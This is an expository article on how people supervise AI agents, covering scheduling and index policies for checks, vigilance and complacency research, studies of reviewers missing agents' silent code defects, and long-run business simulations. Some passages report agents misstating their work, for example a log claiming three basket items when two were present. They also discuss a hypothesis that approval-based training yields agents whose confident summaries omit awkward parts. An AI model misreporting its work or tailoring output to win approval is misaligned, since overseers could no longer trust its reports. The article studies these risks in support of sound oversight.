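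The formula needs care because the queueing time depends on the number of agents. With ten agents it is ten minutes, which gives a fan-out of 4. With four agents it is less than two minutes, which gives 7.6. The fan-out matches the number of agents at about six. The formula also counts waiting as the operator's time, though an operator who hasn't noticed a problem is free to do something else. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit that allows for human delays, not as a prediction of how many vehicles a person can control. They also cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the table, that threshold would limit an operator to seven agents.

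### Ranking failures the operator knows about

Suppose several agents have failed and the operator knows it. Each has a loss rate L and needs p hours of repair. The operator repairs them one at a time and wants to minimize the total loss.

Take two failures, i and j, that are next to each other in the queue. If the operator repairs i first, j waits an extra pᵢ hours, which costs Lⱼpᵢ. If j goes first, i waits an extra pⱼ hours, which costs Lᵢpⱼ. The other failures are unaffected because the two repairs together take the same time in either order. So i should go first if Lⱼpᵢ is smaller than Lᵢpⱼ, which is the same as

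Lᵢ/pᵢ > Lⱼ/pⱼ

The operator can keep swapping neighbouring systems that are in the wrong order until no such pairs remain. The systems are then ranked by loss rate divided by repair time.

| Failure | Loss rate | Repair time | Loss rate / repair time (in hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 an hour | 60 minutes | 300 |
| B | $100 an hour | 10 minutes | 600 |
| C | $200 an hour | 30 minutes | 400 |

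In the order B, C, A, the repairs finish after 10, 40 and 100 minutes, and the losses are about $17, $133 and $500, a total of $650. An operator who ranks by loss rate alone repairs A, then C, then B, and loses about $767. That is the most expensive of the six possible orders, because the other two failures wait an hour for A. Ranking by loss rate minimizes the total loss when all repairs take equally long. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses this special case for agents waiting for a person's answer, and traces it to a 1956 paper by Smith.

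These totals assume that an agent does harm until its repair is complete. Often the operator can stop it in a minute and repair it later. Stopping is then a separate, very short job, so it goes ahead of nearly any repair. If stopping each agent takes one minute and ends its loss, the operator should stop A, then C, then B, and the total loss is about $17 instead of $650. The shop's owner spent 110 minutes on the cause before shutting down the mail. Shutting it down at 08:20, five minutes after opening the complaint, would have kept about 200 statements from going to the wrong people. A stopped agent may still cause some loss, for example because customers are waiting for replies, and the operator can rank the repairs by that remaining loss.

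The rule also assumes that losses build up at a steady rate. Suppose that A will make an irreversible $2,000 payment in 75 minutes and that the operator can't just stop it. The order B, C, A finishes A after 100 minutes and now costs $2,650. The order B, A, C finishes A after 70 minutes and costs $700, the lowest of any order. An operator therefore has to look for approaching irreversible actions before ranking anything by ratio.

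Repair times are usually guesses. If they are uncertain but independent of each other, the operator can use their averages in the ratio, as long as each repair is finished once begun. But a repair that should have taken ten minutes and has already taken forty may no longer belong first, and the operator should rank it against the other jobs again, using the time it still needs. New failures can also arrive during repairs. Klimov proved that a fixed ranking of job types is still optimal for a large class of such queues when each waiting job does harm at a steady rate, according to *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, a review by Niño-Mora (2023).

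### When an agent might solve the problem itself

In all of these cases, a failure remains until a person deals with it. Language-model agents can sometimes find what they need while they wait, so the ranking no longer holds. Wang and colleagues study several agents that each lack one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. An agent can search old records, ask the manager, who answers one question at a time, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer.

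They prove that no score calculated separately for each task always puts the right question first. Their example has three agents with nothing else to do:

| Agent | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 compared with 6.14 for answering B first. If C is waiting too, the manager should answer B first, for 7.36 compared with 7.65 for answering A first, even though nothing about A or B has changed. The choice changes because B and C will probably both still need an answer after the manager answers A, whereas if the manager answers B while A searches, there is a 75% chance that only C is left.

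Wang and colleagues propose a method that calculates the cost of each task on its own, and then the extra cost when each pair of tasks has to share one person. It then chooses the next step that minimises the estimated total. Ten agents need 45 pairwise calculations, which is manageable, while an exact solution for all ten at once usually isn't. Suppose a manager is available half the time, and two agents with delay costs of 4 and 1 per period both need an answer that no search can find. The less urgent one waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the manager adds 2 to the total cost. In 864 invented cases with three or four tasks, the method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and its costs were 18% to 31% lower than those of three common rules for when to ask.

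They also found that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than one without, because it can work while it waits. In one of their examples, letting agents withdraw a question after finding the answer raised the chance from 50% to 75% that the person had to answer, but still lowered the total cost slightly. An operator who rewards agents for asking less may therefore be causing delays. The model assumes that answers and successful searches are always correct, so it doesn't cover an agent that finds a wrong delivery time in an old order and carries on. It also assumes that the system knows how likely a search is to succeed.

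### Ranking agents whose state is unknown

Suppose an operator has time to look at one of two agents, and neither has raised an alert. If failures begin at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that an agent has failed since the last look, t hours ago, is

1 − e^(−λt)

Multiplying this by L gives the expected loss rate, which is what the agent is probably costing per hour at this moment.

| Agent | λ per hour | L per hour | Last look | Chance of failure | Expected loss rate |
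|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support mail | 0.1 | $50 | 1 hour ago | 9.5% | $4.80 an hour |
| Billing | 0.01 | $200 | 12 hours ago | 11.3% | $22.60 an hour |

The operator should check the billing agent first, even though it is ten times more reliable than the other agent. It has gone unchecked for so long that it is now slightly more likely to have failed, and its failures are four times as expensive. Losses that either agent has already caused don't affect this choice, since checking can only prevent further losses.

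The time a check takes matters, as it did for repairs. If the operator needs half an hour to go through the billing records and five minutes for the mail, the expected loss rate per hour of checking is $45 for billing and $57 for mail, so the mail should come first.

### Restless bandits

Ranking agents by their current expected loss rate ignores how soon each one will need another look, so it can send the operator back to the same agent too often. Mathematicians call the full problem the restless bandit problem. In the original bandit problem, a gambler chooses which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") to play next, and the machines left alone do not change. Gittins and Jones showed that the gambler can calculate a number, or index, for each machine separately, and that playing the machine with the highest index is optimal.

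In 1988 Peter Whittle dropped the assumption that the options not chosen stay as they were, and the resulting model is called a restless bandit. It fits agents, which can fail while the operator is looking elsewhere, but it is much harder to solve. Ten agents with five possible conditions each have almost ten million combinations, and the best choice can depend on the whole combination. Niño-Mora reports a proof that the general problem belongs to a class for which nobody expects a fast exact method.

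Whittle got round this by considering one agent at a time and supposing that the operator is charged for every look. Looking now is worthwhile only if the charge is low enough. The Whittle index of an agent in its present condition is the charge at which looking now and waiting are equally good. *Some Indexable Families of Restless Bandit Problems* (Glazebrook, Ruiz-Hernandez and Kirkbride, 2006) describes it as a charge for service. The operator calculates the index for each agent separately and attends to the agent with the highest one.

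For agents that only need regular checks, the index comes from turning round the check-interval formula. It is the cost of a check at which the best interval would end exactly now:

index = λLt²/2

The index is $2.50 for the support-mail agent and $144 for the billing agent, so billing still comes first, but the two rankings differ later on. Suppose the operator checks one agent an hour, and a check ends any failure at once. Ranking by expected loss rate soon settles into two checks of the mail agent for each check of the billing agent, and the two agents together lose $6.90 an hour on average. Ranking by the index alternates between them, and the average loss falls to $6.67 an hour. The improvement is only about 3%. It arises because the simpler ranking ignores how quickly the mail agent's expected loss rate climbs back after a check, which means that checking again an hour later reduces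 losses little.

### How well the index works

Whittle conjectured that his rule becomes nearly optimal when there are many systems and many people to look after them. *On an index policy for restless bandits* (Weber and Weiss, 1990) examined the case where both numbers grow in proportion. Niño-Mora explains that the conjecture is false in general but holds under a stability condition that is usually hard to check. One person with ten agents is far from that limit, so simulations are better evidence for that case.

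Machine maintenance is one of the most thoroughly studied uses. Glazebrook and colleagues model machines that deteriorate until servicing restores them to perfect condition, with running costs that may include an expensive breakdown. They prove that the index exists for every machine of this kind, and report very strong performance in 8,000 test problems. Their operator can see each machine's condition, but *A near-optimal maintenance policy for automated DR devices* (2014) deals with a few repair crews and many electrical devices whose condition shows only through noisy meter readings. This is similar to the position of operators who know their agents only through logs and summaries. For a single device, the best policy is to send a crew as soon as the estimated probability that it is healthy drops below a threshold.

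*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to modelling the supervision of agents. In its simulations, robots travel through a series of waypoints and sometimes get stuck until an operator helps. On problems small enough to solve exactly, the index policy was at most 13% worse than the optimum, and the gap was largest when each operator had the most robots. On larger problems it beat three simpler policies, and a reactive policy did worst. The index policy can send an operator to a robot that is still moving but about to enter a difficult stretch.

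The method has requirements that AI agents may not meet. An index exists only if raising the charge for attention never makes attention worthwhile in a condition where it wasn't before. This requirement is rarely the obstacle in practice. Between 940 and 999 of 1,000 random robot problems met it, depending on how heavily Dahiya and colleagues discounted future costs. It is harder to obtain the probability of each kind of failure, with and without help, which the calculation also needs. Researchers have developed ways to learn an index from experience, but an operator whose agents seldom fail will learn slowly.

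The robots also fail independently of one another, whereas ten agents may share a model, a set of instructions and a database. If the checkout company renames a field, every agent that reads it may fail on the same night. An operator who finds one failure should then immediately check the other agents that use the field, even if somebody checked them recently. A separate index for each agent doesn't account for these shared causes of failure.

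Olsen and Goodrich warn that a bad automatic score may be worse than simply visiting every robot in turn. If the score measures lack of progress, it will keep sending the operator to a robot with a broken wheel that would be better abandoned. A security system that shows the guard whichever camera detects the most movement will show waving trees during a windstorm. An agent that fills its log with harmless error messages could take up an operator's time in the same way. Operators can guard against this with little extra effort by reserving some checks for visiting agents in turn, so that even the lowest-scoring agent eventually gets one.

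### Choosing which upkeep to do

Upkeep is harder to rank because nothing has failed yet, so there is no loss rate to compare. Engineers using reliability-centred maintenance, a method that grew out of airline maintenance in the 1960s and 1970s, list what a system should do, how it might fail to do it, and what each failure would lead to. They then use those consequences to judge how much prevention is justified.

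| Consequence | How to recognise it | Example in the shop | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Nobody would notice in normal running | The duplicate test passes because it looks for an old address format | Insert a known duplicate regularly and see whether the test finds it |
| Safety | It could injure someone or do comparable harm | Customers receive other people's order histories | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level, or redesign the job |
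| Operational | It interrupts the work | The mail password expires and no statements go out | Renew it early if that costs less than the interruption |
| Other | It costs only the repair | The agent calculates points for a loyalty scheme that has closed | Correct it when convenient |

Counting a privacy breach as a safety failure stretches the original category, which covers injury and sometimes environmental damage, but the reason for treating safety separately still applies. For operational and other failures, the engineer compares the cost of prevention with the cost of the failures it would prevent, and may decide to let something break. For safety failures, low cost doesn't justify a preventive measure that leaves the risk too high. If no maintenance can reduce the risk enough, somebody has to change the system itself.

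A hidden failure may do no harm on its own, but it removes the protection against some other failure, which is why engineers ask about it first. An outdated test draws no complaints, so an operator who ranked upkeep by complaints would never get to it.

### Multiplying risk scores

Many engineers rank failures with a risk priority number. They score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get a number from 1 to 1,000. They start with the failure that has the highest number. The method is quick, needs no failure data and makes people discuss detection separately, which ranking by severity alone would not.

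Multiplying the scores can put failures in the wrong order. Suppose the shop scores misdirected statements 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 4 for detection, which gives 72. Badly formatted statements get 3, 6 and 5, which gives 90 and puts them first. If each extra point means about three times as much harm, three times as many failures or three times as long before anyone notices, then each point roughly triples the expected loss, and the failures should be ranked by the sum of their scores. The sums are 15 for misdirected statements and 14 for badly formatted ones, so the misdirected statements have about three times the expected loss, even though multiplication ranks them second.

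Very different failures can also get the same number. A severe failure scored 10, 2 and 3 ties at 60 with a trivial one scored 2, 5 and 6. The 1,000 combinations of scores produce only 120 different products. The number also ignores how long a failure takes to fix, so one that needs a week of work can rank equally with one that needs a five-minute change.

Even rough estimates in real units avoid most of this. If a failure happens once in 500 hours, costs $100 an hour and goes unnoticed for eight hours, it costs an average of $1.60 per hour the agent runs. If an hour of work at $60 prevents the failure, that work pays for itself in less than 40 hours of running. The estimate may be wrong by a factor of three, but the operator can see which of the four numbers is doubtful and try to improve it. Safety failures still need a separate decision, since an unacceptable failure can have a low expected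 cost if it is very unlikely.

### When repairs crowd out upkeep

An urgent repair almost always takes priority over an hour of upkeep. Suppose that one hour of neglected upkeep causes an extra failure every two weeks, and that each failure costs $300. Putting off the upkeep then costs about 90 cents for each hour of delay, while the current failure may be costing hundreds of dollars. Repairing first is the right choice each time, but if another repair is always waiting, the upkeep never happens and the number of repairs grows.

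A small model shows how this can get out of hand. An operator has 35 hours a week for a group of standing agents. Upkeep takes ten hours a week, and if it is all done there are ten failures a week, which take two hours each to repair. That leaves five hours spare. Every hour of upkeep left undone adds half a failure a week, or one hour of repairs, until somebody does it. The operator always repairs first. If U hours of upkeep are undone at the start of a week, repairs take 20 + U hours and leave 15 − U for upkeep. Ten more hours of upkeep fall due, so at the end of the week the undone hours are

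U + 10 − (15 − U) = 2U − 5

or zero if that is negative. The tipping point is five hours. After a bad week that leaves four hours undone, the backlog falls to three, then one, then nothing. After a week that leaves six hours undone, it grows to 7, 9, 13 and 21 hours over the next four weeks. In the fifth week, repairs alone need 41 hours, more than the operator has. Nothing about the agents differs between the two cases except two hours of upkeep in one week.

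The figures are invented, and in practice skipped upkeep doesn't lead to failures so predictably. The important points are that spare time is limited and that skipping upkeep creates more work than it saves. In the same model, the operator can recover from the six-hour backlog by doing all 16 hours of upkeep first. Seven hours of repairs then have to wait until the second week and two until the third, when the operator catches up. The operator should stop the agents waiting for repair in the meantime, so that the owner loses some output but the agents do no further damage. Switching off one or two of the least useful agents also works, because it reduces both upkeep and failures. An operator who starts new agents in every quiet week will have no spare hours when the next bad week comes.

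## Experiments on people who supervise automation

In the models so far, each check has a fixed chance of finding a failure. Psychologists have measured that chance since the 1940s, mostly with people watching radar screens and cockpit instruments, and lately with people reviewing the work of AI agents. The chance depends on how long someone has been watching, what else they are doing and how rarely the machine fails.

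### Watching for hours

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed more signals the longer they were on watch. In his clock test, published in 1948, participants spent two hours watching a pointer jump round a dial in equal steps and responded whenever it made a double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Interrupting them with a telephone call partly restored their performance.

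This decline, known as the vigilance decrement, matters when a person monitors agents live. It hardly affects an operator who reads an agent's log for ten minutes and returns to other work, but it would affect somebody paid to watch agents all night. An employer who wants such a watch should probably rotate people about every half hour, since much of the decline comes early.

### Reliable machines and busy people

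Most operators have other work to do while an agent runs. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults a flight simulation with three tasks at once. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored four gauges. Every ten-minute block contained 16 gauge malfunctions. The program corrected most of them, and the participant had ten seconds to spot each one it missed.

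In one group, the program's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for half of these participants and nine for the others. In the second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the program was imperfect and instructed them to catch the malfunctions it missed.

From the second block on, people with the changing program caught significantly more of its failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant group stayed low. Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the program caught nine malfunctions or 14. When the program stopped working for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but didn't catch up.

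Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in the same kind of simulation. After about 20 minutes, people whose program had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose program's reliability varied. But when the gauges were the only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. So the participants were able to see the failures, but missed them because they were attending to other tasks that needed their attention. An operator who has delegated a job to an agent does the same. That may even be a sensible use of attention, as long as the failures do little harm.

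The automation in these experiments failed every few minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had it fail only once, and found that participants with several tasks were more likely to miss the failure late in a session than early. Their experiment is closer to the situation of the shop's owner, whose agent merged records correctly for an hour before it loosened its rule.

### Failures that almost never happen

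People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had participants search cluttered pictures for a tool. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later paper on the same problem, reports that these participants missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

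Suppose an operator with the same miss rates reviews 1,000 pieces of an agent's work. If 500 are faulty, the operator misses 7% of them, or 35. If ten are faulty, the operator misses 30%, or three. When the agent makes 50 times fewer mistakes, only about 12 times fewer get through, because the operator is about four times as likely to miss each one. The better agent is still much safer, but an operator who assumes that review will still catch 93% of the mistakes will underestimate how many get through.

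The effect may be stronger for even rarer failures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the problem in professionals, namely radiologists and airport screeners.

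Some of these misses are hasty answers. When other researchers let participants correct their last response, participants caught their mistakes. This suggests that an operator who approves an agent's work with one click would benefit from having a minute to undo the approval.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and other researchers tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was giving searchers short bursts in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, though this also led to more false alarms. A company could copy this by planting known errors in an agent's output and immediately telling the reviewer which ones they missed, though the reviewer would waste some time on work that was fine.

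### Taking over from a machine

An operator who finds a failure then has to understand it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this stage with a navigation task partly automated by an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. After the program failed, participants with poor situation awareness, or grasp of what was going on, took longer to decide what to do. Participants who had kept more control of the task lost less of this awareness. Endsley and Kiris attribute the loss partly to the shift from doing a task to passively taking in information about it.

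A different experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues found no such drop in performance. Participants worked by hand for ten minutes, handed one of the three tasks to a program for ten, and then took it back. Over four rounds, they did no worse after taking a task back than before handing it over. But they hadn't supervised the program closely. The researchers had built small deviations into its work, and participants noticed 50% of them when the program was steering, 40% when it was monitoring the gauges and 25% when it was managing the fuel.

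The two results are compatible if taking over is harder when the operator needs to know more of the history. Someone who takes back the steering can see on the screen where the target is and start correcting. The shop's owner needed 110 minutes to find out which of 800 merges were wrong and what the agent had done with them since. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) similarly concludes from a longer list of earlier studies that more automation improves routine performance, but reduces situation awareness and makes recovery worse when the automation fails.

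### Several machines at once

In Cummings and Guerlain's experiment, each operator redirected several missiles in flight. Performance held up with eight or twelve missiles and dropped with sixteen. One person could handle as many as twelve because the missiles flew themselves and needed only an occasional decision about a new target. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* adds that supervision of several vehicles or robots gets worse when operators are short of time or the display is cluttered.

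Researchers have begun to run similar experiments with AI agents. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), people supervised several coding agents at once, with and without an interface designed for monitoring them. They finished an average of 5.69 of six tickets, or small programming jobs, with the interface and 4.19 without it. Afterwards, they expected to be able to supervise 1.44 more agents in future when they had the interface, but their trust in the agents' output and their confidence in delegating without watching didn't change significantly. The number of tickets finished doesn't measure how many mistakes people caught, and operators who respond to a better interface by starting more agents may give each one as little attention as before.

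In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a large technology company give three errands at once to Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that uses a web browser. The agent had to put a pizza in an online basket, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 31 attempts that ran to the end, 16 produced a wrong result.

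In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got to the right answer. Another participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket on the screen held two. Nobody did the errands one at a time for comparison, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors people missed because they were handling three errands at once.

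### Programmers checking an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on what people do when they supervise an agent. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python did six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could read, run or change the code, or question the agent, and the code had to pass a set of tests before they handed it in.

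The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that made the tests fail and a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. The researchers told participants beforehand that the tests covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. They were mostly unaware of the rest. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

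| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without going through all of these steps.)

Nearly everyone checked something, but many of the checks couldn't have found the problem. In one task the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 23 of the 71 tasks participants made only general checks. In another five they produced the output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

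Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they found the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, but part of this gap is surely time spent fixing the defect.

Participants were almost as confident after a miss as after a success, so their confidence would be a poor guide to which work needs a second reviewer. Their sense of how thorough they had been was more useful, provided each person was compared only with themselves. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough, out of five, on the one they caught. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably separate good supervision from bad, so a device that warns operators when they stop paying attention is still some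 way off.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second result comes from only six people. One of 11 also looks too low for their explanation. If the extra care had simply worn off, participants should have done no worse than before they had seen a failure in that round, when they fixed 39%. Chance and differences between the tasks probably account for some of the gap, since the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

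### Coming back to a finished run

Psychologists measure how disruptive an interruption is by the resumption lag, the time between the end of the interruption and the first action on the old task. In their experiments, the interruptions usually last seconds or minutes, and the participants have done the earlier part of the task themselves. An operator returning to an agent did none of the earlier work and may have been away all night, so these measurements give only a lower limit on the operator's resumption lag.

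The second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues comes closer to unsupervised use. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, imagined that they had left Magentic-UI running and come back to a finished answer. They had to judge the answer after seeing one of three summaries of the run, and they could always open the full record.

| Summary of the run | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when it was right | Mean time |
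|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable. The flowchart showed them that approach, which may be why it did worst. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different questions and the researchers made the summaries by hand.

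For their third study, they built an interface around the checklist and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than people using the old interface were. An operator with such a tool could review more runs in a day while missing about the same share of errors and worrying less about them.

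The times in the table are a useful estimate of the interaction time in the fan-out formula, even though they include thinking aloud and typing an explanation. If agents work alone for 45 minutes and each result takes 6.5 to 8.7 minutes to judge, one person can supervise six to eight agents. That workload leaves no time to correct anything, and participants accepted a large share of the wrong answers even when they took that long to judge them.

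### What carries over to agents

Complacency should carry over well to supervising agents, because their operators also have other work and agents also behave the same way for long stretches. People reading logs and alerts should also miss rare problems, as people in the experiments missed rare targets. But somebody watching a gauge or looking for a tool knows what they are looking for. Reviewers of code or a report first have to work out what could be wrong with it, and many of Dissanayake's participants never did. Detection rates from the older experiments are therefore probably higher than reviewers of agents' work would achieve.

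Even the newer experiments make detection easier than it would be in practice. People miss more errors when errors are rare, but two thirds of the agent's answers were wrong in both Dissanayake's tasks and the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The low stakes may have had the opposite effect. One of Dissanayake's participants told the researchers that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more carefully if something had been at stake. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, criticise controlled studies of this kind more broadly, because most use artificial tasks in which people only verify an answer.

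The largest difference is that the participants were present. An absent operator cannot catch a failure until the next check, and may miss it then. The check-interval model can combine the wait for the next check with the delay added by missed failures. If each daily check has an independent 39% chance of finding a failure, as in Dissanayake's experiment, the mean detection delay is about 49 hours, compared with 12 hours if every check were perfect.

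One advantage of being away is that an operator who comes back rested to a finished run can take as long as they like to check it, without the decline that Mackworth measured. None of these experiments shows whether operators take that time. No participant returned after a night away to an agent that was still changing a live database, or looked after a standing agent for months while it failed once or twice. An experiment on such long-term supervision would be slow but not difficult. Researchers could give people a real weekly job to delegate, plant a failure in the seventh week and record when each person noticed.

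### Whether agents wear down their overseers

In these experiments, an operator supervised for an hour or two. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem grows over months and years, because supervising agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation deprives operators of practice but still leaves them to handle the rare cases it can't.

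They start from the premise that a good overseer needs attention, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing, and enough skill to judge it. Agents produce more text than anyone can read and ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. People who delegate a task also stop practising it, and those who learn it with an agent from the start may never acquire the skill.

Mitchell and colleagues then describe a feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If a tired overseer approves work because the explanation sounds fluent, training on that approval could produce agents whose work is easier to approve, with confident summaries and plans that leave out the awkward parts. This could happen without any developer intending it, and it would make the next overseer's judgment worse.

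Some parts of this argument have much stronger support than others. The experiments above support the claim that people supervise reliable machines poorly. The evidence that supervising agents erodes skill over time comes mostly from programmers' own accounts and from research into other kinds of AI use, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Dissanayake's frequent users of agents were no worse at finding defects than the others, although a group of 36 is too small to rule out a moderate effect. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as potential.

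Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. But Dissanayake's participants did adapt to some extent. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, because they aimed their checks better, not because they checked more often. Between the two rounds, however, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had actually performed. An operator whose agent has a hidden failure gets no such feedback, so this kind of adaptation depends on somebody auditing approved work.

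Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs help, but not that they will solve the problem. They point out that an explanation can be wrong or can lead the overseer to settle on an opinion too early, and that no interface cures the fatigue of a long session. They also want companies to add breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI. The evidence on tools is mixed. Listing the agent's assumptions seems to help people spot wrong answers, but the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built on that idea mainly saved time. There is less evidence for the organisational measures, because Mitchell and colleagues take them from other fields and don't test them on people supervising agents.

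The third view is that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on approvals can't produce them if the approvals come from worn-down overseers. Their reply doesn't answer the simplest argument for this view, that fewer mistakes mean fewer missed mistakes, even if people become worse at catching each one. But some errors don't originate in the agent. Several of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants changed what they wanted after seeing a partial or finished result, for example by adding dishes to an order once they had seen the menu. Somebody would still have had to check the order before it went out, no matter how reliable the agent was.

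## Tests of what goes wrong in long runs and what later review finds

Tests of AI systems can show how agents fail when nobody corrects them, and whether a later reviewer can detect those failures. Most researchers have tested how agents fail, and far fewer have tested whether reviewers notice.

### Errors over many steps

Even an error rate far below the 5% per step in Anadkat's 20-step example adds up over a long run. If an agent makes independent errors in 0.5% of its steps, about 78% of 300-step runs will contain at least one error, and half will contain one by about step 138.

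Like that example, this calculation ignores self-correction. If the agent repairs four out of five errors before they matter, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.1% per step, and 74% of runs finish without one. Errors also cluster, and one may make the next more likely, as in the model by Yan and colleagues. The average run in this example contains 1.5 errors. If they always come in groups of five, there are 0.3 groups per run. About 74% of runs then contain no errors and the rest average nearly six, so the operator sees a series of clean runs and then a very bad one.

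Failures also cluster by task. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 tasks based on procedures at a payments company. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 64% of them correctly in one attempt at each. GPT-6 Sol attempted each task three times and succeeded in 61.3% of runs. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, GPT-6 Sol would have succeeded all three times on 23% of the tasks, but it did so on 40%. An agent that has done a job well several times is therefore more dependable at that job than its average score suggests, and rerunning a failed job is less likely to help.

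### Running a business for three months

The longest tests put agents in charge of simulated businesses, where early mistakes change what happens later. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) had 16 models buy fresh produce for a wholesaler over 90 simulated days. The agent starts a new conversation every morning and knows the past only through the business records and its own notebook. It orders stock and, when there isn't enough, decides whether to buy the missing goods locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price or send its restaurant customers short deliveries. In two thirds of the tasks, customers who receive short deliveries gradually order less.

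| Buyer | Average profit over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Program written to follow expert practice | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Simple buying rule that never changes | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna (the worst model) | −$8,667 |

The other 12 models also did worse than the simple rule. *CEO-Bench* (2026) had slightly older models run a simulated startup for 500 days. Only three ever finished with more than their starting cash, and a rule-based program again did better than all of the models.

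Bansal and colleagues studied nine models in detail and found that they often noticed a problem without acting on it. After seven days without broccoli, GPT-6 Astra wrote about the shortage in its notebook but kept ordering too little and ran out on nine of the next ten days. Models wrote down a demand forecast in 136 cases and stocked less than 60% of the forecast in 107 of them. In 69 of the 323 runs with customers who reacted to short deliveries, models connected falling orders to their own short deliveries. They protected all six customers within three days of making that connection in only 12 of those runs. The figure of 12 understates the models' performance, since some had protected most customers before orders could fall.

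Other runs went wrong because of a false assumption. Claude Opus 5.5 decided on day 33 of one run that orders were falling because of outside demand, and didn't start protecting its customers until day 71. Grok 4.7 chose to leave protection off until it saw evidence that short deliveries reduced orders. Its unprotected customers' orders fell to 11–20% of normal, but on day 89 it still listed the question as unresolved in its notes.

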